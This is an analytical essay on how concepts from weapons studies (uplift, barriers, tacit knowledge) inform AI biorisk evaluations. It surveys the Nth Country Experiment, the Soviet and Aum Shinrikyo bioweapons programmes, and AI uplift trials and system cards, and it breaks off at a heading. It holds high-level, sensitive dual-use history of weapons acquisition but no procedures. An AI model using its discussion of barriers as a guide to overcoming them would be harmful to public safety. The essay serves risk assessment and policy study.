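# Uplift, barriers and tacit knowledge: concepts from weapons studies in AI risk assessment

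## Uplift, barriers and tacit knowledge in plain terms

Researchers and AI companies use the ideas of uplift, barriers and tacit knowledge to judge whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. Uplift is what the model adds to a person's abilities. Barriers are the obstacles that stop most attempts. Tacit knowledge is skill that written instructions do not convey. Long before chatbots existed, scholars used barriers and tacit knowledge to explain why expensive weapons programmes often disappointed their sponsors. AI companies now use the same ideas to decide how to release a model.

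### A beginner bakes a loaf

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with what the same person could do without it. Suppose 100 people who have never baked try to make sourdough, a bread that often goes wrong, with a good recipe, an ordinary oven and the internet, and 20 of them produce a decent loaf on the first try. Another 100 beginners have the same things plus a chatbot, and 30 of them succeed. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the uplift is 10 extra decent loaves per 100 beginners. The same person can't make a first attempt both with and without the chatbot, so researchers compare similar groups and use the results of the group without it to estimate how the other group would have done on its own.

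The figure of ten extra loaves depends on the baseline, which is the set of tools we assume the person has without the model. Here the baseline includes the internet. If the comparison group had only the recipe, perhaps only 5 in 100 would succeed, and the chatbot would seem to account for 25 extra loaves, even though neither the chatbot nor the people using it had changed. For most purposes the comparison with the internet is fairer, since almost anyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine.

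A barrier is anything that makes an attempt fail or stall. The usual barriers to building weapons are a lack of material, skill, money or organisation. For someone baking bread, they might be stale flour, a dead culture or a job that leaves no free afternoon. At any given time, one barrier tends to matter far more than the rest. If the oven will not get hot enough, the loaf will be pale and dense however good an explanation of fermentation the baker has. The oven is then the binding barrier, the one that currently determines whether the attempt succeeds. If the baker replaces the oven, another barrier will bind, quite possibly the baker's skill at handling dough.

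The recipe itself contains knowledge of two sorts. Weights, temperatures and times are explicit knowledge: someone can write them down, and a reader who never meets the author can use them. But the recipe also tells her to knead until the dough feels smooth and springy, which is true and nearly useless to a person who has never felt such dough. What the experienced baker has at that point is tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has put into words, or that nobody can, and that people normally learn by practice or from someone who already has it. (Some of it could go on paper if anyone took the trouble, some sits in the body, and some belongs to a team and to no single member.)

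A chatbot may help with tacit as well as explicit knowledge. Our beginner can photograph her slack, sticky dough, ask what is wrong, and learn that her flour absorbs less water than the recipe's author assumed. Many bakers know this but never mention it in a recipe. But the chatbot may also give a wrong answer confidently, and a beginner would struggle to notice. The ten extra loaves might come from better information, something close to tutoring, or just encouragement that kept people baking, and we can't tell which by counting loaves.

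When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine in the 1980s, a member of the team apprenticed herself to a hotel baker and described how he worked the dough as a "twisting stretch". The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi presented this as a case of tacit knowledge made explicit and built into a machine. For *The bread-making machine* (2007), an article in the journal *Organization Studies*, researchers tested that claim by making bread with and without a breadmaker and comparing the actions involved. They concluded that the machine mimics only a few of the baker's actions and that the people around it supply the rest. *Articulating Tacit Knowledge* examines what the phrase did if it did not convert the skill into words, and whether talk can improve a practice whose core cannot be put into words.

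Both readings of the bread machine matter for AI. If the only concern is the loaf, it doesn't matter who supplied the skill, because the loaf exists either way. But it matters a great deal for predicting whether the next beginner will succeed, since that person may have nobody nearby to supply the skill.

### The two fields

Researchers in weapons and nonproliferation studies examine why states and groups succeed or fail in acquiring weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article in *International Security*, argued that political scientists had never systematically worked out how people acquire specialised weapons knowledge and use it well, and that analysts had come to believe such knowledge spreads easily. Her cases ranged from the large American and Soviet programmes to the smaller efforts of South Africa and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo. In none of them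 did gathering the information and the experts guarantee success. Management, the organisation of work and the social environment also affected how far a programme got, and secrecy hindered progress by restricting the flow of knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, described bioweapons development as slow, difficult and costly work that rarely delivers the expected results, however much the sponsor spends.

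Much of the science involved is dual use, meaning that the same research can be used for medicine, industry or weapons. This is why nobody can simply withhold the knowledge, and why it is hard to distinguish a helpful biology assistant from a dangerous one.

The other field consists of companies that build large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and produce text in response to requests. Developers test these models before release and publish the results in a system card, a public document on what a model can do and what safeguards it has. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is a fairly typical example. Its table of contents reflects dual use, listing tests of medicinal chemistry and genomics as beneficial capabilities and, under preparedness, question sets on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biorisk knowledge.

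Several kinds of test go under the name of evaluation, and they differ in what they can establish.

- A benchmark is a fixed, standardised set of tasks on which developers score and compare models.
- A controlled trial compares people: researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the model, and measure what each group achieves.
- A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle real biological materials.
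- In silico work happens only on a computer.

A simulated laboratory is still in silico, however realistic it looks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated wet-lab workflow OpenAI's model could carry out on its own. The equivalent for a beginner baker would be a baking video game. Doing well at the game is evidence of some ability, but it doesn't test whether the player can handle real dough.

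The distinction has large practical consequences. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on a benchmark of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher's post published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The researcher then worked with Active Site, a research group, on a controlled trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with language models or a group with only the internet, and gave them eight weeks of laboratory tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group had no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks, the most demanding measure, but showed signs of modest benefit on individual tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares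 the published studies, lists an in silico study of 57 novices in which models raised accuracy by a factor of 4.16. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) These results do not contradict one another, because the tasks, models and measures all differ, but someone who knew only one of them would judge the danger very differently depending on which one it was.

Time pressure pushes developers toward the faster tests. In one outside assessment, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group received access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Those three weeks were too short for an eight-week trial. Decisions about a particular release will often rest on benchmarks, and on judgements about what the benchmarks mean, rather than on experiments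 with people.

Those decisions are already real ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" is a much weaker finding than "showed". It may still be a good enough reason for caution when the possible harm is so large, but it leaves open how much the models would in fact have helped. (Many companies now write this sort of reasoning into capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards.)

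### From explaining the past to forecasting

An idea developed to explain past weapons programmes is now used to forecast what software will let people do. It is unclear whether the idea suits this purpose, and there are reasons for doubt even before looking at any data. Historians can work backwards from a programme's known outcome to its causes, whereas forecasters have only a new model, an imagined user and an outcome that everyone hopes never to observe. Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, so testers rely on proxy tests, which are safe tasks or question sets that stand in for the dangerous ability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns that performance on a proxy does not always predict what people do in the real setting, and proposes that researchers show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before relying on it for more distant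 ones. Even an accurate reading of history could still mislead, because no programme on record had an AI tutor that was available at any time and trained on most of the published literature.

A concept carried over from weapons studies to AI risk assessment should keep its meaning and predict results. If tacit knowledge means know-how that text does not convey, for example, then novices who get help as text should gain most on planning and looking things up, and should still stall on tasks that need practised manual skill. A trial can test this. If the novices complete the manual steps easily, the concept will have kept its meaning but made a wrong prediction about language models, which would be useful to know.

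A term is distorted when people keep using it but change its meaning. Suppose a benchmark's makers describe it as a test of tacit knowledge, but every question has a correct written answer. Since someone has already put the answers into words, the benchmark measures explicit knowledge, some of it rare and hard to find. It may still be an excellent test of something dangerous. But people may then reason that, because a lack of tacit knowledge held back past weapons programmes, a model that scores well removes that barrier. That conclusion might be true, but the history of those programmes doesn't support it, because the benchmark didn't test the kind of knowledge they lacked.

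The term "uplift" already shows some of these symptoms. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, which is close to its plain meaning in the kitchen example. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations contradict one another. By its account, the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves uplift studies for harmful use by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the improvement of one model version over another, which leaves out the user. The paper prefers "treatment effect", partly because "uplift" implies that the model helps, when a chatbot that gives bad advice about dough could reduce the number of loaves a baker makes.

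Baselines can also shift unnoticed. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an Anthropic system card in which graders estimated how long it would have taken to reproduce teams' model-assisted reports without the model. Their estimate was 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. This is a baseline of a kind, and it does concern people's work, but it is an estimate of what would have happened and deserves less trust than an observation from a control group.

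Even a sound comparison can miss a lot if it records only whether the task succeeded. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that uplift "is not well defined" and recommends measuring success at several points along a task and recording how people use the model. In the kitchen, that would mean noting whether the culture was alive, the dough rose, the baker followed the advice and there was bread at the end.

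AI risk assessments are most likely to distort the idea of barriers by leaving some out. Ouagrham-Gormley's obstacles include poor management and the strain that secrecy puts on a group, and a test of one person at a keyboard measures neither. Such a test is fine as long as nobody treats the obstacles it can measure as the full list.

The opposite error is to explain too much with one concept, for example by attributing novices' failures in the lab entirely to tacit knowledge because the model helping them scores well on benchmarks. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed transcripts of the Active Site trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Wrong advice is a failure of explicit knowledge, and a better model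 might correct it without users becoming more skilled at lab work. If "tacit knowledge" is just a name for whatever went wrong, it can explain any result after the fact but can't help predict one. To be useful, the concept has to identify, before the trial begins, the steps at which people will get stuck.

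## Tacit knowledge in the history of weapons programmes

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the middle of the twentieth century, partly for political reasons. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces it to Polanyi's fear that governments would take control of science, as he believed Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had already done. In Britain, the followers of J. D. Bernal wanted the state to plan research. Polanyi replied that much of a scientist's know-how is so personal that no state could possess it, and that only people who had done research could sensibly manage it. As he put it, "We can know more than we can tell." The idea later proved useful for explaining weapons programmes, even though states plan these heavily.

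Polanyi's remark doesn't explain why people can't tell all they know. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that someone could write down but has not, perhaps because nobody noticed that it mattered. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. Most people who ride a bicycle can't say how they balance, and a list of instructions wouldn't help a child who has never tried very much. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A person riding a bicycle through heavy traffic has to know what drivers and pedestrians in that city expect of one another, which none of them could set out in full.

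Different kinds of tacit knowledge often occur together. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley retells a story about physicists who measured the quality of sapphire by hanging it from a greased thread. Soviet groups reported results so high that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated his method. He greased the thread with oil from human skin, while the British used animal grease. That trick can be explained in a sentence, so it was weak tacit knowledge. But some people's skin was too dry and other people's too oily, and the British group needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet figures. They might have given up before then if they hadn't watched somebody succeed.

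The remedy depends on which kind of tacit knowledge is missing. A better manual can supply weak tacit knowledge, but it can't teach physical skills or turn strangers into a working team. Ouagrham-Gormley builds on Collins but uses a simpler division. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book with her reply, quotes her two categories: know-how that people could put into words but still pass on only through direct contact, and know-how that they can't put into words and that takes long collaboration to pass on.

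### Could designers forget the bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the idea of tacit knowledge to argue against the conventional wisdom that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's argument starts from the work of bomb designers. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, expected the hard part to be producing the uranium or plutonium, and thought the bomb itself would then be simple. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi write that Edward Teller recalled a colleague advising him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

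By the 1990s, the laboratories had computer programs that simulated a nuclear explosion, some of them a million lines long. The designers whom the two sociologists interviewed were emphatic that these programs had not made design knowledge explicit and still needed human judgement. Dennis reports that between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests served to check the programs rather than a particular weapon, and that designers were often happy if a result came within 25 percent of the prediction. Dennis also reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level.

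If this judgement exists only in people and passes only between people, it is lost when they die unless they have trained successors. Textbook physics would survive a long period of disarmament, but a country that then wanted a bomb would have to do something closer to inventing it than copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore make the controversial claim that nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. They also thought that a ban on nuclear testing could have some of this effect without any disarmament.

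Such losses do happen on a small scale. In the early 2000s, the American government tried to reproduce a foam material used to coat Trident missile warheads. Experienced specialists had retired, and the work ran into delays and rising costs. The example comes from Ouagrham-Gormley's book, and Eden and colleagues repeat it. But it also shows the limit of the claim, since the loss made the material slower and more expensive to produce but not impossible.

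The two sociologists argued that later builders reinvent the bomb, citing countries that tried to copy the American one. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but still took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different design.

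These delays are weaker evidence than they seem. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war. Nobody can say how much of the four years was due to this and how much to missing skill. Pakistan is a fairer test. According to news reports that Dennis treats with some caution, China gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and this seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani programme.

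The second American weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore, California, in 1952, comes closer still to a pure case of copying. Its staff had access to all of Los Alamos's documents, yet their first two tests failed, one with an explosion so weak that it left the test tower standing. But the Livermore designers had set out to build something quite different from the Los Alamos weapons, so even this is not a pure case. Each of these examples could have another explanation, though it would be surprising if lack of experience had played no part in any of them.

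Dennis draws a more modest conclusion than uninvention. He expects a programme without the relevant tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but not to stop. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower". The record supports this conclusion much better than the idea that a determined state could be unable to relearn the craft.

### A credible design from open sources

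In May 1964, the Livermore laboratory began an experiment that seems to count against the importance of tacit knowledge. It paid physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. It began with two physicists, and a third replaced one who left in the second year. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment. The United States had been the first country to build the bomb and the Soviet Union the second, and the organisers wanted to know how hard it would be for the nth, a country with fairly modest technical means. They asked for a weapon that, in small numbers, would significantly affect such a country's foreign relations.

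The physicists finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible, but this is uncertain because the government blacked out much of the summary before releasing it in 2003. The experienced designer who edited the report told the two remaining participants that their weapon was comparable to the one dropped on Hiroshima.

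This counts against the view that bomb design can be learned only through apprenticeship. None of the three had served one. They had the open literature, a physicist's general training, and the knowledge that a bomb was possible, which nobody had at the start of the Manhattan Project. The three physicists did not get stuck, as they should have if a credible first design needed know-how that only weapons designers had.

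Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device, put together reasonably quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. Much of the judgement they described belonged to designers who were improving an advanced arsenal, and a small country might not need it. The experiment therefore refutes the strong claim that tacit knowledge blocks even a basic design, but not their weaker claim that tacit knowledge is needed to get from a basic design to a refined one.

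Nobody in the Nth Country Experiment obtained material, machined a part or assembled anything, and the people who did such work in the American programme had tacit knowledge of their own. Because a design is a document, the experiment tested the part of the job in which documents ought to help most. The physicists also didn't have to find out for themselves whether their design would work, because experienced designers at the laboratory could tell them. A real nth country would have no such colleagues, so it would have to trust its own calculations or carry out a test, which might well fail, as Livermore's first two did.

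### What the bioweapons scientists remembered

Biological weapons programmes handle living organisms, whose behaviour varies with their surroundings and with the person handling them, so we might expect practical skill to matter more there than in nuclear work. Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, tested this on a former Soviet production facility in Kazakhstan. She concluded that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to produce a militarily useful biological weapon, because the work also depends on skills that people build up through experience. In her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel criticised the habit of looking at technical factors and ignoring social ones, which she called a technological frame. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014)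 that tacit knowledge got too little attention in discussions of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and that this distorted governments' view of the threat from dual-use science.

Vogel also studied a civilian virology experiment of the early 2000s, which Ouagrham-Gormley describes in the Hear This Idea interview. The experiment depended on one preparatory step that students learn and that looks simple, though some people in the New York laboratory did it better than others. A Belgian researcher spent about a year there learning the step and eventually succeeded. Back in Belgium he could not repeat it, and the scientists involved thought a difference in the water might be the cause. Even the New York group sometimes failed, and it tried to prevent this by keeping its supplies as constant as it could.

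This story involves two separate problems, though people often tell such stories as proof of tacit knowledge. The researcher's year of practice gave him a skill, which he presumably still had when he got home. He failed there because of a fact about the local conditions that nobody knew, even tacitly. Measurement can reveal facts of that kind, and once someone has identified the cause, anyone can read about it.

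For the 2012 article and the 2014 book, Ouagrham-Gormley drew on archives and on her interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She and a colleague also spoke to technicians, managers and administrators. Veterans of the American programme told her that they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about the organisms they worked with. At one Soviet institute, founded in the 1970s with leading virologists, the staff needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced people from another facility trained them.

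Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian scientist whether a terrorist group could produce a biological weapon, and he said that of course it could, because it was easy. She then asked him to go through the work from beginning to end. At each stage he remembered something else the group would have to know or another specialist it would need. He eventually conceded, as American veterans also did, that it was not so simple.

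Retired specialists may overstate how hard their work was, because they like to think it was hard. That is less of a worry than usual here, since the veterans' first reaction was the opposite. Still, the interviewer's questions may have steered them toward difficulties, and someone who lists everything his old programme used is not necessarily listing what every programme would need. I would trust the veterans more on what their own work involved than on what a terrorist group could do without.

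The book compares five programmes:

| Programme | Duration | Estimated cost | Result, according to Ouagrham-Gormley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 60 years | $35 billion | Several weapons using traditional agents; work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs that did not meet military requirements |
| Iraq | 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years alone | Ineffective bombs |
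| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The Soviet Union spent some 50 times as much as the United States, or a little over 20 times as much per year. These ratios are rough because the sums come from different decades and economic systems. Yet Ouagrham-Gormley says, in her reply in Eden and colleagues, that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved only about as much as the American one, even though it had started 20 years earlier.

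The programmes' staff also differed in expertise. She describes Aum Shinrikyo's staff as novices, meaning people with a general education in the subject but no practical expertise. Most scientists in the Iraqi and South African programmes were specialists in some field but had never developed weapons. Only the two superpowers had people with directly relevant practical experience, but they also had the most time and by far the most money, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the expertise contributed by itself.

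Stepnogorsk, a Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, received written protocols and samples from the facility that had begun the work, but its staff could not reproduce the process until members of the original team joined them. Because the documents and samples stayed the same while the people changed, the case is about as close to an experiment on tacit knowledge as this history offers.

Stepnogorsk is an imperfect example of the importance of tacit knowledge. In her reply to the reviewers, Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the work was still under development when it moved there, and that the production process was completed only in the early 1980s. If so, the protocols described an unfinished process, and some of what the newcomers supplied may have been ordinary research rather than unwritten know-how. We also can't tell whether the plant had lacked hands-on skill, unrecorded details or the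 habits of a team that had worked together for years. But a threat assessment that counted only protocols, samples and equipment would have dated Stepnogorsk's ability to produce the weapon much too early.

After the Soviet collapse, the United States and other governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes, often working on the same organisms, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Ouagrham-Gormley says in the interview that this was her first instinct too. She and her colleague then compared the facilities and found that expertise belonged mainly to individuals at some and to teams at others. Where it belonged to teams, paying their members to stay together preserved the knowledge that the programme was meant to let fade.

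### Why secrecy gets in the way

If know-how passes mainly through contact, anything that limits contact slows learning. A covert programme has to limit contact because its first priority is to avoid detection. Managers divide the work into compartments, spread it over several sites and tell each group as little as possible about the others. Someone with a problem may never learn that a colleague has already solved it. The Soviet leadership deliberately avoided links between the parts of its programme, which caused a great deal of trouble when work moved from small laboratory quantities to production.

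Secrecy also affects who does the work. Eden and colleagues describe covert programmes that chose people for loyalty rather than scientific ability, as Iraq did when the regime replaced its professional scientists with Ba'ath Party loyalists. Fear of discovery led Aum Shinrikyo to move its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji, and it lost know-how in the move. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from noticing bad work. In the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and in Aum Shinrikyo, where failure brought punishment, staff reported results they had faked.

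The faking probably owes more to fear than to secrecy, though the two are easily confused because tyrannies and cults tend to have both. The Manhattan Project was also secret, and it succeeded. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers, credits Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, with minimising bureaucracy and promoting exchange between parts of the project. So a programme can hide from the outside world and still let its own people talk, provided a government is willing to guard its perimeter. A terrorist group, or a state that expects inspectors, lacks that protection.

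Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that inspections under the treaty could disrupt a violator's work even if they never detect the violation. Scientists constantly adjust their procedures without recording the changes, so a team that has to hide everything in a hurry may be unable to resume from where it stopped.

None of this applies in quite the same way to somebody working alone. A lone person has no compartments and nobody to mistrust, but has no colleagues either, and can't ask an expert for help without taking a risk. (A chatbot changes that part of the situation, at least, since a person can put questions to it without telling anyone they know.)

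### How far the record stretches

Eden and colleagues all admire Ouagrham-Gormley's book, but their reviews also raise objections. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear programmes, complains that she never clearly defines success for a programme. Without a definition, he argues, nobody can tell how reliably the obstacles she describes would prevent an attack. He thinks her cases suggest that it may be easier to cause mass death than to produce a weapon that satisfies an army, since armies want precise targeting, predictable effects and protection for their own troops. He points to an accidental release from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which he thinks might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown toward the town. The programme was still struggling to produce proper battlefield weapons years later.

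She replies that the book does define an effective weapon, as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, though she concedes that the definition should not have been in a footnote. By that standard, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded, even though their armies were dissatisfied, and the other three failed. She says that the Sverdlovsk accident involved something still under development, and that a dangerous agent alone is not a weapon.

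That settles the question of definition, but I don't think it answers Hymans's worry. If he is right about the wind, an unfinished product that did not yet count as a weapon nearly caused a catastrophe. This point has limits, because it took a large state programme to have such material in the first place. But it does mean that the time a programme took to satisfy its generals is a poor estimate of how long it took to become dangerous.

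Hymans notes that South Africa's programme succeeded in its main assignment, which was to supply death squads linked to the apartheid regime with the means of assassination. It counts as a failure only if judged by a goal it was never given. Ouagrham-Gormley leaves out the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who carried out a crude biological attack in Oregon in 1984, because they aimed at localised contamination rather than mass casualties. This fits her definition, but it means that the record of failure is partly a record of very ambitious projects. Someone with smaller ambitions would face fewer of the same obstacles.

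Causes are harder to establish than goals. Philip Egert, another reviewer, counts eight factors in her framework, three inside a programme (organisation, management style and social setting) and five outside it, including foreign help, political priority and money. With eight factors and only five cases, many different combinations of weights would fit the outcomes equally well. In reply to Montgomery, who had hoped for a table comparing every case on every factor, she said that the interactions are so complex that a table might oversimplify them. That is fair, but the same complexity makes it hard to say how much of any failure was due to tacit knowledge.

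Hymans asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if, as the book maintains, its organisation was the opposite of what good use of knowledge requires. He suggests that its great size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists room to escape Moscow's control, whereas Iraqi scientists could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this, saying that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous because the KGB and the Communist Party were present in every facility. She adds that South Africa's programme had complete freedom, which its director used to enrich himself. She credits the Soviet successes to particular directors and officials who overcame the system.

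Her South African example refutes the idea that scientists do well whenever politicians leave them alone, but her explanation of the Soviet successes is less satisfying. If bad organisation explains the failures and exceptional individuals explain the successes, the theory can explain either result, so a forecaster would need to know in advance whether the next programme will have such an individual.

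There is even less evidence about terrorist groups. Aum Shinrikyo is the only one in the book, and Ouagrham-Gormley grants that its money, organisation and stable surroundings made it more like a state than most such groups. Groups that are at war or on the run may face additional obstacles, and Egert suggests that one is the lack of a reliable electricity supply. He adds that many groups would prefer explosives, which are cheaper and work on the planned day. If a group never attempted a programme like Aum Shinrikyo's, we can't tell from its history whether it could have succeeded, and the record leaves out programmes that nobody discovered.

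Montgomery suggests that if these weapons are so hard to produce, hostile groups could be left to waste their time on them. In reply, Ouagrham-Gormley cautions against reading too much into her own book. She says the weapons are very difficult but not impossible to produce, and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another."

Technology can change the context. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying genetic material. At first it required a technician with "golden hands", and the skill was hard to transfer. Manufacturers later standardised the method and built much of the skill into a machine, so a new user now mostly needs training on the machine. The debate over synthetic biology came to centre on whether biology as a whole is changing in the same way. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts it, because machines rarely automate every part of a task and their users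 still have to recognise and correct errors. Montgomery is not sure that her evidence can settle the matter. The Soviet programme failed to produce weapons from engineered organisms, but it was so badly run that its failure is weak evidence of what a competent organisation could have done with the same techniques.

In her introduction to the reviews, the sociologist Lynn Eden uses the newer gene-editing tools as a test case and asks exactly when, and under what circumstances, tacit knowledge matters. A history of five programmes can suggest looking at the move from small quantities to large ones, the transfer of work to a new site, and the handling of organisms new to the team. It can't show how many of the difficulties in these areas a new tool would remove, because finding that out requires watching people use the tool.

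## Barriers and the step-by-step model of weapons acquisition

A step model describes weapons development as a series of stages, each of which must succeed. It breaks the question of whether somebody could build a weapon into smaller ones that different experts can answer. The method comes partly from engineering. Quantitative risk assessment began with engineered systems, as Righetti (2025) recounts in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, and analysts later applied it to bombs on aircraft and to nuclear terrorism. But two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

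### Material first

For most countries that want a nuclear weapon, the main barrier is an early step, obtaining fissile material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large facilities and specialised equipment. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a credible design, but without fissile material they were still far from having a bomb. Better designers would help a country little until it had the material. Governments therefore concentrate their controls on this step by inspecting plants, accounting for material and restricting equipment exports. Analysts can also judge a country's progress fairly well by watching what it buys and builds.

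In her book, Ouagrham-Gormley objects to applying this picture to biology. Many dangerous organisms occur in nature, and most of the equipment has ordinary uses in medicine and industry. An analyst who assumes that material is the main obstacle will therefore find hardly any obstacle and conclude that biological weapons are cheap and easy to acquire. In Eden and colleagues, the reviewer Philip Egert quotes her complaint that this "front-end/material-based nuclear model" gives a distorted and even apocalyptic view of the threat. He also quotes a former Department of Homeland Security official who wrote in 2015 that the world was one rogue microbiologist away from a potentially devastating attack. Egert knows of no programme or research that supports this claim.

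Ouagrham-Gormley argues that using the material is the hard part, because living organisms lack the predictable physical properties of uranium and plutonium. Much of the difficulty comes late in development, as it did at Stepnogorsk, so an assessment that only counts purchases will miss it.

Exaggerated claims may also have encouraged the people they were meant to warn about. Egert cites a remark by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, that the organisation became interested in these weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, came to suspect that the American warnings were meant to trick terrorist groups into wasting their time.

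The objection has limits. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, points out that more recent American policy documents give expertise equal footing with technology and materials, so part of Ouagrham-Gormley's criticism was already out of date. Materials also remain a barrier for some people. A state with its own research institutes can get most of what it needs without attracting attention, but someone without an institution may struggle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) notes that some experts think novices still face significant difficulty in acquiring equipment and regulated materials, and in carrying out complex procedures. Barriers differ between kinds of actor, so a claim about "the" barrier to biological weapons is incomplete unless it specifies which kind it applies to.

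### How AI assessments draw the chain

People who assess AI risk needed a chain that starts before the purchase of materials and also covers later stages. Sandberg and Nelson published one in 2020. As *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes it, their "biorisk chain" begins with an intention, which may be malicious or misguided. The intention leads to an idea, then to biological data, living material and testing, and finally to release. The nuclear model was designed for governments that had already decided they wanted a bomb, so a stage for motive would have added little to it.

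Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, then asked how AI tools affect the individual steps. They explain in *Report launch*, a summary of their work, that they wanted to make a more specific case for where and how AI might contribute to misuse, partly so that others could find places to intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adapts their 2023 chain for a figure that marks the tasks where people can use general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, and those where they can use specialised models trained on biological data.

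A figure like this helps a reader who thinks of "AI and bioweapons" as a single problem. But a mark beside a task means only that someone can use the tool for it. The same mark could mean that the tool makes an easy task slightly easier or a nearly hopeless one feasible. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), notes that evaluations find different amounts of assistance at different stages, so the number of marks does not measure uplift.

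The two kinds of mark are also getting harder to keep apart. AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools for people who would not know how to use them, although the 2026 report finds little research on how much easier this makes things. It adds that evaluations usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several from beginning to end, and that this makes it unclear whether the evaluations understate or overstate the risk. (OpenAI's question sets, which follow five stages, divide the work in a similar way.)

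### What multiplication does to uplift

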